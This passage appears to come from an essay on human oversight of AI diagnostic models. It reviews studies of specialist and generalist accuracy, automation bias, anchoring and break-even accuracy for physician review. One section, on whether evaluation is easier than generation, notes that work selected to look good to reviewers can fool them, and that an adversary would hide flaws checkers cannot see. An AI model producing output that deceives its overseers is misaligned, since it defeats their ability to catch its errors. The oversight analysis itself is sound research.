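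Becker's Hospital Review also reports that the dermatologists were 13.3 times as accurate. This must be a ratio of odds, since no one can be right more than about twice as often as a doctor who is right about half the time. Chen answered "not necessarily" when asked whether the findings should decide which doctor a person with a worrying lesion sees, according to UW Medicine's *Who will you contact about that worrisome skin lesion?*.

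Dermatologists also miss some melanomas. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) describes a review of 11 studies that followed more than 2,500 patients. Dermatologists identified 78.6% of melanomas, missing about one in five, and correctly ruled out melanoma in 75.2% of other lesions.

### X-rays, scans and heart tracings

In radiology, most of the evidence comes from studies in which subspecialists, who mainly read scans of one part of the body or one group of patients, re-read other radiologists' scans. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) collected 46 studies of double reading, including 17 with a subspecialist as the second reader. The rates of disagreement vary widely. Neuroradiologists found clinically significant errors in 0.4% of 1,081 emergency head scans. At a children's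 hospital, paediatric radiologists had major disagreements with 22% of 773 reports from outside the hospital. In patients with head and neck cancer, a subspecialist changed the interpretation in 41% of 136 cases.

Geijer and Geijer warn that these discordance rates may be inflated, because the second reader was also the reference standard. Two of the studies compared some of the disputed reports with a later diagnosis or another standard. The second reader was more accurate in 84% of those reports in a study of 4,534 brain and spine scans, and in 90% at the children's hospital. Discordance was 7.7% in the first study and 22% in the second, so the formula *D*(2*q* − 1) from the previous section gives accuracy gaps of about 5 and 18 percentage points. Both estimates are rough, because only some disputes had an independent answer and a scan can have more than two possible readings.

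A Danish study in the same review compares accuracy more directly. Radiologists classified lung nodules in 841 patients with colorectal cancer, which can spread to the lungs. Sensitivity was 74% for the original readings and 92% for a thoracic radiologist's readings. Specificity was almost perfect for both.

In the largest study, Cascade and colleagues evaluated readings of 485,661 chest X-rays at an American institution and found no difference in the total rate of incorrect diagnoses between chest radiologists and other radiologists. But the other radiologists made significantly more mistakes that seemed obvious. Geijer and Geijer note several possible biases that complicate the conclusions. A set this large probably includes many straightforward X-rays, which could hide a difference on the difficult ones.

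The obvious mistakes fit less well with the biopsy results, in which generalists did nearly as well as specialists on clear cases. This may be because a radiologist has to find an abnormality before interpreting it, and can miss a shadow that is plain once somebody points it out. In another American study in the review, 64% of the errors were failures to notice an abnormality. By contrast, a pathologist in the biopsy studies had only one slide to examine per case, and in the breast study the panel had chosen that slide as representative.

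Specialists also seem to find more major discrepancies when they check other people's reports. In a study of emergency body scans, core members of a hospital's abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the 742 reports they reviewed, compared with 2.0% of the 561 reviewed by less specialised members. The two groups reviewed different scans, so the reports may explain some of the difference.

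Heart specialists have a smaller lead in reading electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. NEJM Clinician summarises a review of 78 studies in which practising physicians were right 69% of the time, while cardiologists and cardiology trainees were right 75% of the time. These averages come from different tests, so the two groups did not all read the same tracings.

### Emergency patients and treatment outcomes

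Tests on slides and photographs leave out most of what a doctor does with a patient. Studies of real care include it, but they can't guarantee that generalists and specialists face the same cases. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients whom a Swiss emergency department admitted to its hospital's internal medicine wards. Junior doctors saw the patients and discussed each one with a senior colleague, who sometimes called in a specialist from another field. The researchers classed the emergency diagnosis as discrepant with the ward's final diagnosis for 52 patients (10.1%), not counting discrepancies over conditions that nobody could reasonably have identified on arrival.

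When a specialist had seen the patient, the odds of a discrepancy were 70% lower, so a discrepancy rate of 12% would fall to about 4%. Ackfeld and colleagues warn against concluding that the specialists caused the difference. The senior doctors decided whom to call, and they sometimes called a cardiologist or neurologist because a heart attack or stroke was already obvious and needed urgent treatment. Ward doctors may also be less willing to overrule a specialist, which would reduce the number of changed diagnoses without making diagnoses more accurate. Another weakness is that the sample covers only 515 of the 3,971 patients admitted to the wards during the study.

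Comparisons of patients' health under generalist and specialist care have the same problem. Smetana, Landon and Bindman (2007) reviewed 49 studies of patients with a single condition that might fall within one specialist's field. Of these, 24 favoured specialist care, 4 favoured generalist care and 13 found no difference. In the other eight, the result varied with the outcome or the doctor's experience. Researchers were less likely to have considered other features of the doctors and their practices that could explain the result in studies that favoured specialists. They did so in 3% of possible instances, compared with 15% in studies that found no difference or favoured generalists.

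A hospital can also assign patients to a specialist in the wrong field, who is then a generalist for that case. *Relevant vs non-relevant subspecialist for patients hospitalised in internal medicine* found no significant difference in deaths, readmissions or length of stay after adjustment for other factors, but the researchers had no measure of how ill the patients were. Outcomes are also an indirect test of diagnostic accuracy, because a generalist who knows the patient well may compensate in other ways for reaching a diagnosis later than a specialist would have.

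### The gap by task and difficulty

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures, and a negative gap means that generalists did better. The breast figures compare the expert panel of Elmore and colleagues with the practising pathologists, so they probably overstate the gap. The mole figures come from Piepkorn and colleagues.

| Task and type of case | Specialists | Generalists | Gap (points) |
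| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast biopsy: invasive cancer | 97 | 96 | 1 |
| Breast biopsy: benign | 91 | 87 | 4 |
| Breast biopsy: DCIS | 97 | 84 | 13 |
| Breast biopsy: atypia | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Mole biopsy: benign | 90 | 94 | −3 |
| Mole biopsy: thicker invasive melanoma | 74 | 71 | 4 |
| Mole biopsy: moderately dysplastic | 31 | 21 | 10 |
| Mole biopsy: severely dysplastic or in situ | 52 | 33 | 19 |
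| Mole biopsy: thin invasive melanoma | 57 | 34 | 23 |
| Skin photograph: easy acne case | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Skin photographs: 46 diseases, three guesses | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Skin examination: melanomas identified | 86 | 50 | 36 |
| Skin examination: other lesions ruled out | 81 | 91 | −10 |
| Electrocardiograms | 75 | 69 | 6 |

In the biopsy studies, specialists were more accurate than generalists by a few percentage points at most on clear cases and by 10 to 32 points on borderline ones. The gap doesn't simply grow with difficulty. Both groups did worst on moderately dysplastic moles, but the gap there was only 10 points because specialists were also wrong 69% of the time. The gap was widest on cases that most generalists got wrong but specialists got right more than half the time. Specialists still made many errors on those cases, and dermatopathologists misclassified 43.5% of thin invasive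 melanomas.

So the first premise of the argument from medicine, that generalists are right less often than specialists, holds for borderline and serious cases but not for every mix of cases. When most cases are harmless, generalists can match or beat specialists' overall accuracy by calling more cases harmless. A hospital that compared its pathologists only by overall accuracy could miss the difference in how many melanomas they find.

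## Checking an answer compared with reaching one

Specialists' greater accuracy on borderline cases matters for oversight only if they are also better at judging answers. This is the second premise of the argument from medicine. A physician who would never have thought of a rare lymphoma might still be able to tell whether the diagnosis fits the case once it appears in an AI model's answer. AI researchers have argued for years about whether judging an answer is easier than reaching one, and several experiments have measured what doctors do when given a wrong diagnosis.

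### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that AI systems should do most of the research on making AI safe, while people evaluate the results. The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, which Leike supports with examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one.

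Leike's example from academic research is closer to expert judgment. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours. Four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total, yet reviewing committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Agreement doesn't show that the decisions were right, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree 62.5% of the time.

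Leike also lists exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label claims without expensive lab equipment, and poor products often flood the market. A signature is easier to write than to authenticate. Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for instance when a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code. Diagnosis has more in common with these exceptions than with football, because a physician has no scoreboard to check. If a physician wrongly approves a diagnosis of a harmless growth, the evidence may arrive months later or never.

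John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition comes from thinking about problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

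A critic replied below the post that people rarely need to settle such cases. Someone who asks for a tall pile of sand and gets one of doubtful height can ask for a taller one, and someone who receives a program they can't understand can send it back. The response was that an adversary would look for flaws the checker can't see, so the checker wouldn't know to send the work back. This can happen even without an adversary. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* points out that selecting research plans because they look promising to a human reviewer also rewards plans that fool the reviewer.

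The critic also argued that a programmer who can't find a security hole can usually confirm that it exists once somebody points it out. Others objected that confirming a particular flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none. Both points apply to X-rays. A reader can often see a shadow once someone has pointed to it, but a mistaken report of "normal" gives the reader no particular spot to check.

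The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano believes checking is generally easy, which would make it safe to delegate a lot of work. A reply says the claim is only that checking is *easier* than doing the work. Neither version contradicts the second premise. A general pathologist may find it easier to check a diagnosis than to make one, but still check it less well than a dermatopathologist would. Researchers can test the premise directly by giving doctors a mix of right and wrong advice and measuring how often they catch the wrong advice and how often they mistakenly flag the right advice.

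### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran such an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them, so they are the generalists here. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history, written findings and a proposed diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random. In those two, the written findings were plausible and supported the wrong diagnosis.

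Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both sources as performing as well as experts. The doctors rated the advice on seven-point scales, then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and gave their own.

Wrong advice lowered the quality rating by 1.00 point among radiologists and by 0.40 points among the other physicians. The two groups' final decisions differed in the same direction. Each doctor saw exactly two wrong diagnoses, so the share who rejected both and the share who rejected neither give each group's catch rate. Gaube and colleagues also report how much more accurate each group was with right advice, which gives the false-alarm rates.

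| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Rejected one of the two | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected neither | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Catch rate (*s*) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The researchers scored any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the doctor proposed instead. The accuracy under wrong advice, about 50% for radiologists and 38% for the other doctors, is therefore the rate at which they rejected that advice. It doesn't show how many patients would have been diagnosed correctly.

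These figures are direct evidence for the second premise. The generalists accepted more wrong diagnoses and rejected more right ones, so they weren't simply more trusting or more suspicious than the radiologists. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about five times as often as right ones, compared with only about one and a half times as often for the generalists.

The rates also show that the doctors did not check the advice by diagnosing each case independently. Imagine a doctor who ignores the advice, makes a diagnosis, and rejects any advice that differs from it. Let *t* be the chance that this doctor arrives at the true diagnosis, and *w* the chance of arriving at the particular wrong diagnosis that the adviser might propose. The doctor rejects right advice with probability 1 − *t* and wrong advice with probability 1 − *w*, so

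*s* + *f* = 2 − *t* − *w*

Since *t* and *w* are the chances of two different answers to the same case, they can't add up to more than 1, and *s* + *f* can't be less than 1. In the experiment, *s* + *f* was about 0.6 for both radiologists and generalists, so both groups must have accepted many diagnoses that they wouldn't have reached alone.

Following a good adviser can be sensible. It lowers the false-alarm rate, which may be worth a lower catch rate if the adviser is nearly always right. But it can make a doctor a poor safeguard against the adviser's mistakes. A radiologist who could diagnose 70% of these X-rays correctly unaided would catch at least 70% of the wrong diagnoses by redoing the work, while the radiologists in the experiment caught 50%. The experiment had no group without advice, so nobody knows how many they would have diagnosed correctly on their own.

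Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI system, but this distrust gave little protection, because the label made no significant difference to either group's final accuracy. Politeness is also unlikely to explain the result, since the doctors in the X-ray experiment deferred to software about as much as to a colleague. Politeness does, however, affect real second opinions. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) describes Dutch interviews indicating that cancer specialists avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with referring doctors.

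The experiment had only eight cases, and some wrong diagnoses were much more persuasive than others. Doctors did especially badly when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often miss things. The participants were mostly young, and they might have been more careful with a real patient than in an online survey that took 10 to 15 minutes. They felt less confident when they followed wrong advice, so some of them probably had doubts that they didn't act on.

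### Whether an explanation helps

The physician in the forearm example receives a paragraph of reasons along with the diagnosis. Comparing those reasons with the image might help the physician spot a wrong diagnosis, or the reasons might only make it more convincing. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2024 study in which Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists. The study partially replicated the 2021 experiment by reusing its eight X-rays. A simulated AI tool either drew a box around the part of the X-ray that supported its diagnosis (a "local" explanation) or showed a similar X-ray from an earlier case (a "global" explanation).

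| Physicians' final diagnoses that were correct | Box on the X-ray | Similar earlier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped physicians accept right advice but did not help them correct wrong advice. The small difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. With a box, physicians also tended to agree with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

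Accuracy under wrong advice was about 25% here and between 38% and 50% in the earlier study, but this doesn't mean that the physicians here were more gullible, because Prinster and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the physician supplied the right diagnosis. Their figure is therefore the catch rate multiplied by the correction rate. If their physicians rejected wrong advice as often as Gaube's did, the catch rate for this mix of specialties would have been about 0.45, and the correction rate would have been roughly 0.25/0.45, or 0.55. This estimate is rough because the two groups may have rejected advice at different rates, but it suggests that a doctor who spots a wrong diagnosis often can't replace it with the right one.

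Other studies also find that explanations help, mostly when the advice is correct. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found this benefit for doctors who were not radiologists. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions. Those who received explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who didn't. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased lungs, so the improvement seems to have come from fewer false alarms about healthy ones.

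Researchers often measure whether explanations increase trust. Explanations did so in four of the seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*. More trust is an improvement only if it goes mainly to right answers. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread, interviewees most trusted the kind of explanation that best matched clinical reasoning. Another kind let readers verify individual lesions but not how the AI had got from the lesions to the stage. An explanation can therefore help readers find one kind of error without helping them find another.

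### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Doctors resisted wrong suggestions much better in the skin-photograph experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which they listed their diagnoses before seeing the AI model's suggestion. If the suggestion was different, they could keep their list, add the suggestion to it, or make it their leading diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of observations.

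That figure is low partly because the doctors had few correct diagnoses to lose. On images with a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by a statistically insignificant 1.2 percentage points in both groups. If dermatologists were right on 27% of those images before the suggestion and primary care physicians on 14%, as they were in the experiment as a whole, then dermatologists gave up about 4% of their correct answers and primary care physicians about 9%.

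Doctors whose own answers were wrong were easier to mislead. When all three of their diagnoses were wrong and the suggestion was wrong too, dermatologists made the suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary care physicians did so 14% of the time. Generalists also did worse than specialists in the X-ray experiment, but by a much larger margin.

Answering first may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had the choice gave others' advice less weight than their own judgment. A doctor who has already typed "psoriasis" has a judgment to defend, while one who starts with somebody else's diagnosis may just look for signs that fit it.

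But the experiments differed in several other ways that could have had the same effect. Groh and colleagues warned doctors that the AI was "not perfectly accurate", and it gave only the name of a disease, with no supporting findings. Doctors could also compromise by adding the suggestion lower on their list. They learned the correct answer after every image, so they could work out how far to trust the AI. They evidently did, because they changed their answers more often with a more accurate version, even on images where both versions made the same suggestion (47% compared with 40% for dermatologists, and 61% compared with 54% for primary care physicians).

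Doctors made the suggestion their leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often when the button for doing so was at the bottom of the list instead of the top. Since a small change to the screen had this much effect, answering first may not explain the whole difference between the experiments.

In the study of explanations, physicians opened each X-ray before the AI's advice appeared, but they did not have to write down a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, they gave the right answer only about a quarter of the time, so looking first was evidently not enough to protect them. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice might protect them, but none of these experiments randomly assigned some doctors to answer first and others to see the advice first.

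Answering first may also make doctors resist good advice. On the eight main diseases, primary care physicians' leading diagnoses were correct 13% of the time before they saw suggestions from the less accurate version of the AI, and 22% afterward. The AI was right 47% of the time, although it had the easier task of choosing among nine categories. The physicians included the correct diagnosis somewhere on their lists 17% of the time before the suggestions and 47% afterward. Many of them accepted a right suggestion but left a wrong diagnosis above it. An overseer who has to approve a single diagnosis would have to choose between the wrong diagnosis and the right suggestion.

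### When specialists know the first diagnosis

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a randomised trial led by Joann Elmore, tested anchoring more rigorously among specialists who check each other. Her team asked 149 dermatopathologists to read 18 mole and melanoma slides each, then read the same slides again at least a year later. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, nobody told them that the slides were the same.

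In the second round, a random subset of the slides came with another dermatopathologist's real diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than the reader's own first diagnosis. For the rest, the researchers said that no earlier diagnosis was available. This control group is essential because pathologists often change their own diagnoses without any outside influence.

Across 5,322 readings, the dermatopathologists were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class after seeing a more severe diagnosis, and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe class after seeing a milder one. For example, if 20% of readings would have moved up anyway, seeing a more severe diagnosis would raise that to about 30%.

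Some of these changes were for the worse. The researchers always showed readers a diagnosis from a different class than their own, so readers who had been right the first time were shown a wrong one. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that these readers were 1.96 times as likely to move up from a correct diagnosis after seeing a more severe one, and 1.37 times as likely to move down after seeing a milder one. In everyday work many first diagnoses are right, so the trial shows how strongly an earlier diagnosis influences readers but exaggerates how often it misleads them. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the difficulty of the slides may explain the size of the effect, though hard cases are also the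 ones that most need a second opinion.

The dermatopathologists were poor judges of their own independence. Before the trial, 85% said they preferred to receive the earlier diagnosis, according to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022). MDedge reports that 31% said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, while the other 69% said they did somewhat. Milder diagnoses swayed the two groups almost equally. More severe diagnoses had a smaller effect on those who denied any influence (a relative risk of 1.29, compared with 1.64), but the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital therefore couldn't find unbiased overseers by asking doctors whether earlier diagnoses influence them.

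Anchoring need not make the final diagnosis less accurate on average, because the earlier diagnosis may be right. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of combining three dermatopathologists' readings of 100 skin biopsies. In the blinded version, all three worked independently. In the sequential version, the second reader saw the first diagnosis, and the third reader saw both. The final diagnosis was the majority's choice, or the middle one if all three differed. Some of the readings came from an earlier study, so the comparison was not randomised.

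| | Blinded | Sequential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers chose the same class | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three chose the same class, when the final diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

A single reader was right 65.3% of the time, so both methods helped by about the same amount. They differed in how often all the readers agreed on a wrong diagnosis. These percentages imply about 59 unanimous wrong diagnoses per 1,000 biopsies when readers were blinded, and about 90 when they could see the earlier opinions. Third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers. In one case of thick invasive melanoma, 7 of the 16 sequential teams settled on a class at least two steps too mild, and two of those seven were unanimous.

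A hospital may treat agreement between a doctor and an AI model as a sign that the diagnosis is safe. If the doctor saw the model's answer first, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readings, but the patient's record would show the same approval in both cases.

Kerr and colleagues suggest that the second doctor should start with a blinded reading and discuss the case with the first doctor only if they disagree. Few dermatopathologists work this way. When asked when they would read the first diagnosis, 77% said after looking at the slides but before reaching their own diagnosis, and only 11% said after reaching their own. Ruifeng Guo, a Mayo Clinic pathologist, warned in MDedge's article that blinding can also hide facts in the first report that the second doctor needs.

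A physician overseeing an AI model could do the same by recording a diagnosis before opening the model's output. But the physician would have to make a full diagnosis for every patient, and Leike's case for relying on evaluation was that evaluating an answer takes much less work than generating one.

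## Estimating the error that a non-specialist reviewer leaves

A physician who reviews a model's diagnoses will correct some mistakes and introduce others by changing right diagnoses to wrong ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, patients benefit only when the physician corrects more mistakes than they introduce. This depends on the model as well as the physician, because a very accurate model leaves few mistakes to correct and many right diagnoses that the physician could change.

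### The break-even point

Let *a* now stand for the probability that the model is right. An output can end up right in two ways. The model may be right and the overseer may leave its answer alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*). Or the model may be wrong and the overseer may reject its answer and find the right one, which has probability (1 − *a*)*sr*. The accuracy after review is therefore

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*sr*

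The overseer repairs a share (1 − *a*)*sr* of all outputs and spoils a share *af*, so review raises accuracy only if

*sr*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side depends only on the overseer. The right side is the odds that the model is right, which are 1.5 for a model with 60% accuracy and 9 for one with 90%. The two sides are equal when *a* = *sr*/(*sr* + *f*). Review improves the results of models below that accuracy and worsens the results of models above it.

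The earlier example of 100 patients had *s* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5. These are invented figures that keep the arithmetic easy. They put the break-even point at 67%, and for every 1,000 outputs they give:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 80 | 60 | 62% |
| 67% | 67 | 67 | 67% |
| 90% | 20 | 90 | 83% |
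| 99% | 2 | 99 | 89% |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row. If a clinic introduced review when its model was right 60% of the time, and kept it unchanged as the model improved, review would at first raise accuracy by two percentage points, then lower it by seven, and later by ten.

Even a reviewer who repaired every error (*s* = *r* = 1) would lower the accuracy of a model that is 90% accurate unless the reviewer's false-alarm rate was under 11%. For a model that is 99% accurate, the limit is about 1%.

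*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) provides some evidence of this pattern in practice. Primary care physicians edited diagnoses drafted by Google's AMIE and by human clinicians. AMIE's drafts were stronger than the clinicians', and the physicians' edits tended to make AMIE's worse and the clinicians' better.

Human checking can also greatly reduce error. It cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes. The drafts were poor, and a clinician who was at the visit knows roughly what the note should contain. Even then, omissions were harder to find than wrong statements.

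### Rates from the medical studies

Real doctors' rates come mainly from experiments with planted mistakes. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues gives *s* and *f* but not *r*, so the calculation below uses a rough estimate of *r*, 0.55, from the later study by Prinster and colleagues. That study gives the product *sr* directly.

A mammogram experiment also gives *sr*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists scored 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was correct,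 all three groups were right about 80% of the time.

| Overseers and task | *sr* | *f* | Break-even accuracy | A 90% model after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal and emergency physicians, X-rays | 0.21 | 0.25 | 46% | 70% |
| Radiologists, X-rays | 0.28 | 0.10 | 73% | 84% |
| Mixed physicians, X-rays with a box | 0.24 | 0.07 | 77% | 86% |
| Mixed physicians, X-rays with a similar case | 0.26 | 0.15 | 64% | 79% |
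| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 0.20 | 0.20 | 49% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 0.25 | 0.19 | 57% | 76% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 0.46 | 0.18 | 72% | 79% |

At these rates, every group would lower the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time, by 4 to 20 percentage points. The last column is an extrapolation, because the advice in these experiments was right less than 90% of the time. But the result was hardly better at the accuracy the doctors actually faced. In the mammogram test, a reader who accepted all of the last 40 suggestions would have scored 70%. Inexperienced readers scored about 62% and very experienced readers about 71%.

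*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the way an answer is presented changes the rates. In the study, 101 American radiologists assessed 20 cases, and three of the four groups also received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One group received a plain answer, one a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, and one an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's 75–94% of the time when it was right and 25–80% of the time when it was wrong. That puts *f* between 0.06 and 0.25 and *s* between 0.20 and 0.75.

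Radiologists caught 20% to 37% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the ranked list, about 70% when they saw the step-by-step reasoning, and 69% to 75% when they saw the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists find errors, but it may have helped mostly by making them less likely to reject right answers. Each format included only four to seven wrong diagnoses, not always in the same cases, so a single persuasive mistake could change these rates considerably.

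The correction rate is the least known of the three. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in that experiment. It was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning, so by the formula above, the radiologists who saw the reasoning can't have had a correction rate much above 0.53. Outside medicine, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on questions where the AI had low confidence, people who rejected a wrong suggestion were right 28.9% of the time.

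The next table starts with the invented rates and a model that is right 90% of the time, then varies one rate at a time across the range found in these studies.

| Rate | Range, worst to best | Accuracy after review | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-alarm rate, *f* | 0.25 to 0.06 | 70% to 87% | 17 |
| Catch rate, *s* | 0.20 to 0.75 | 82% to 85% | 3 |
| Correction rate, *r* | 0.29 to 0.55 | 82% to 83% | 1 |

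For an accurate model, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the other rates, because it applies to the 90 outputs in every 100 that are correct. If the model were right only half the time, varying *f* over the same range would change the result by about 10 points and varying *s* would change it by about 14, so finding errors would matter most.

A generalist's accuracy can be a poor guide to either rate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, and in some cases the AI had marked one that wasn't there. Without the AI's marks, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated 60–63% of these cases as unremarkable. With the marks, the inexperienced readers did so in 23% of cases, the moderately experienced in 47% and the very experienced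 in 63%. The groups were about equally good at reading these scans, but the AI misled the inexperienced readers much more. With only 30 readings per group, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but a small gap in accuracy doesn't guarantee a small gap in catch rates.

### An overseer who redoes every case

Suppose a physician avoids automation bias entirely by diagnosing every patient alone and always preferring that diagnosis to the model's. The final accuracy is then the physician's own. If the model is right 90% of the time and the physician 75%, this review lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points.

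On yes-or-no questions, if the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the physician has a catch rate of 0.75, a correction rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25. In 1,000 cases, the physician corrects 75 of the model's 100 errors and changes 225 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones. The physician detects errors better than any group of doctors in the X-ray experiments, but patients would be better off if the physician approved every answer unread, because that would leave 100 errors instead of 250.

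The break-even point for this physician is 75%, the physician's own accuracy. To improve on a more accurate model, a physician has to override it only when the physician is more likely to be right. The physician's independent answer is still useful if it serves as a warning rather than as the final decision.

### Approval rates as a measure of accuracy

Clinics may also use review to learn how good a model is. If physicians approve most of its diagnoses, managers may conclude that most of them are right. But the approval rate includes wrong diagnoses that the physicians missed and excludes right ones that they rejected. Let *q* now stand for the approval rate:

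*q* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

With the invented rates, overseers approve 87% of the outputs of a 90% model and 81% of those of a 70% model. A 20-point difference in accuracy shows up as a 6-point difference in approval. Rewriting the formula shows why:

*q* = (1 − *s*) + *a*(*s* − *f*)

Each percentage point of accuracy raises the approval rate by only *s* − *f* points, here 0.3. Overseers with these rates would approve 60% of the outputs from a model that was always wrong and 90% from one that was always right. For the internal medicine and emergency physicians in the X-ray experiment, *s* − *f* is about 0.13, so the 20-point difference in accuracy would produce a difference of less than 3 points in approval.

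The approval rate overstates the 70% model's accuracy by 11 points and understates the 90% model's by 3. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same distortion when AI models grade other models' answers. If the grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the measured accuracy is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above 75%.

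The better model still comes out ahead when *s* and *f* are the same for both models, but they can differ. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a weak judge can rank stronger models in exactly the wrong order. For example, suppose a physician would be right on 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases and approves any answer that matches the physician's own. If one model is right on those 75 and five more, and another is right on the same 75 and fifteen more, the physician approves 95 of the first model's answers and only 85 of the second's, because the first model shares more of the physician's errors.

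| | Model with 80% accuracy | Model with 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right, so the physician approves | 75 | 75 |
| Both wrong, so the physician approves | 20 | 10 |
| Only the model right, so the physician rejects | 5 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 85% |

The better model loses approval for every case that it gets right and the physician gets wrong. This example is extreme because the models never fail where the physician succeeds. But Dorner and colleagues also found badly scrambled rankings when they used an AI judge with 79% accuracy to rank ten leading models on a broad exam. Their mathematics applies equally to human judges who stand in for experts.

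### Correcting the approval rate

If the overseers' rates are known, the formula for *q* can be solved for the model's accuracy:

*a* = (*q* + *s* − 1)/(*s* − *f*)

With *s* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1, an approval rate of 87% gives 0.27/0.3, or 90%, and an approval rate of 81% gives 70%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

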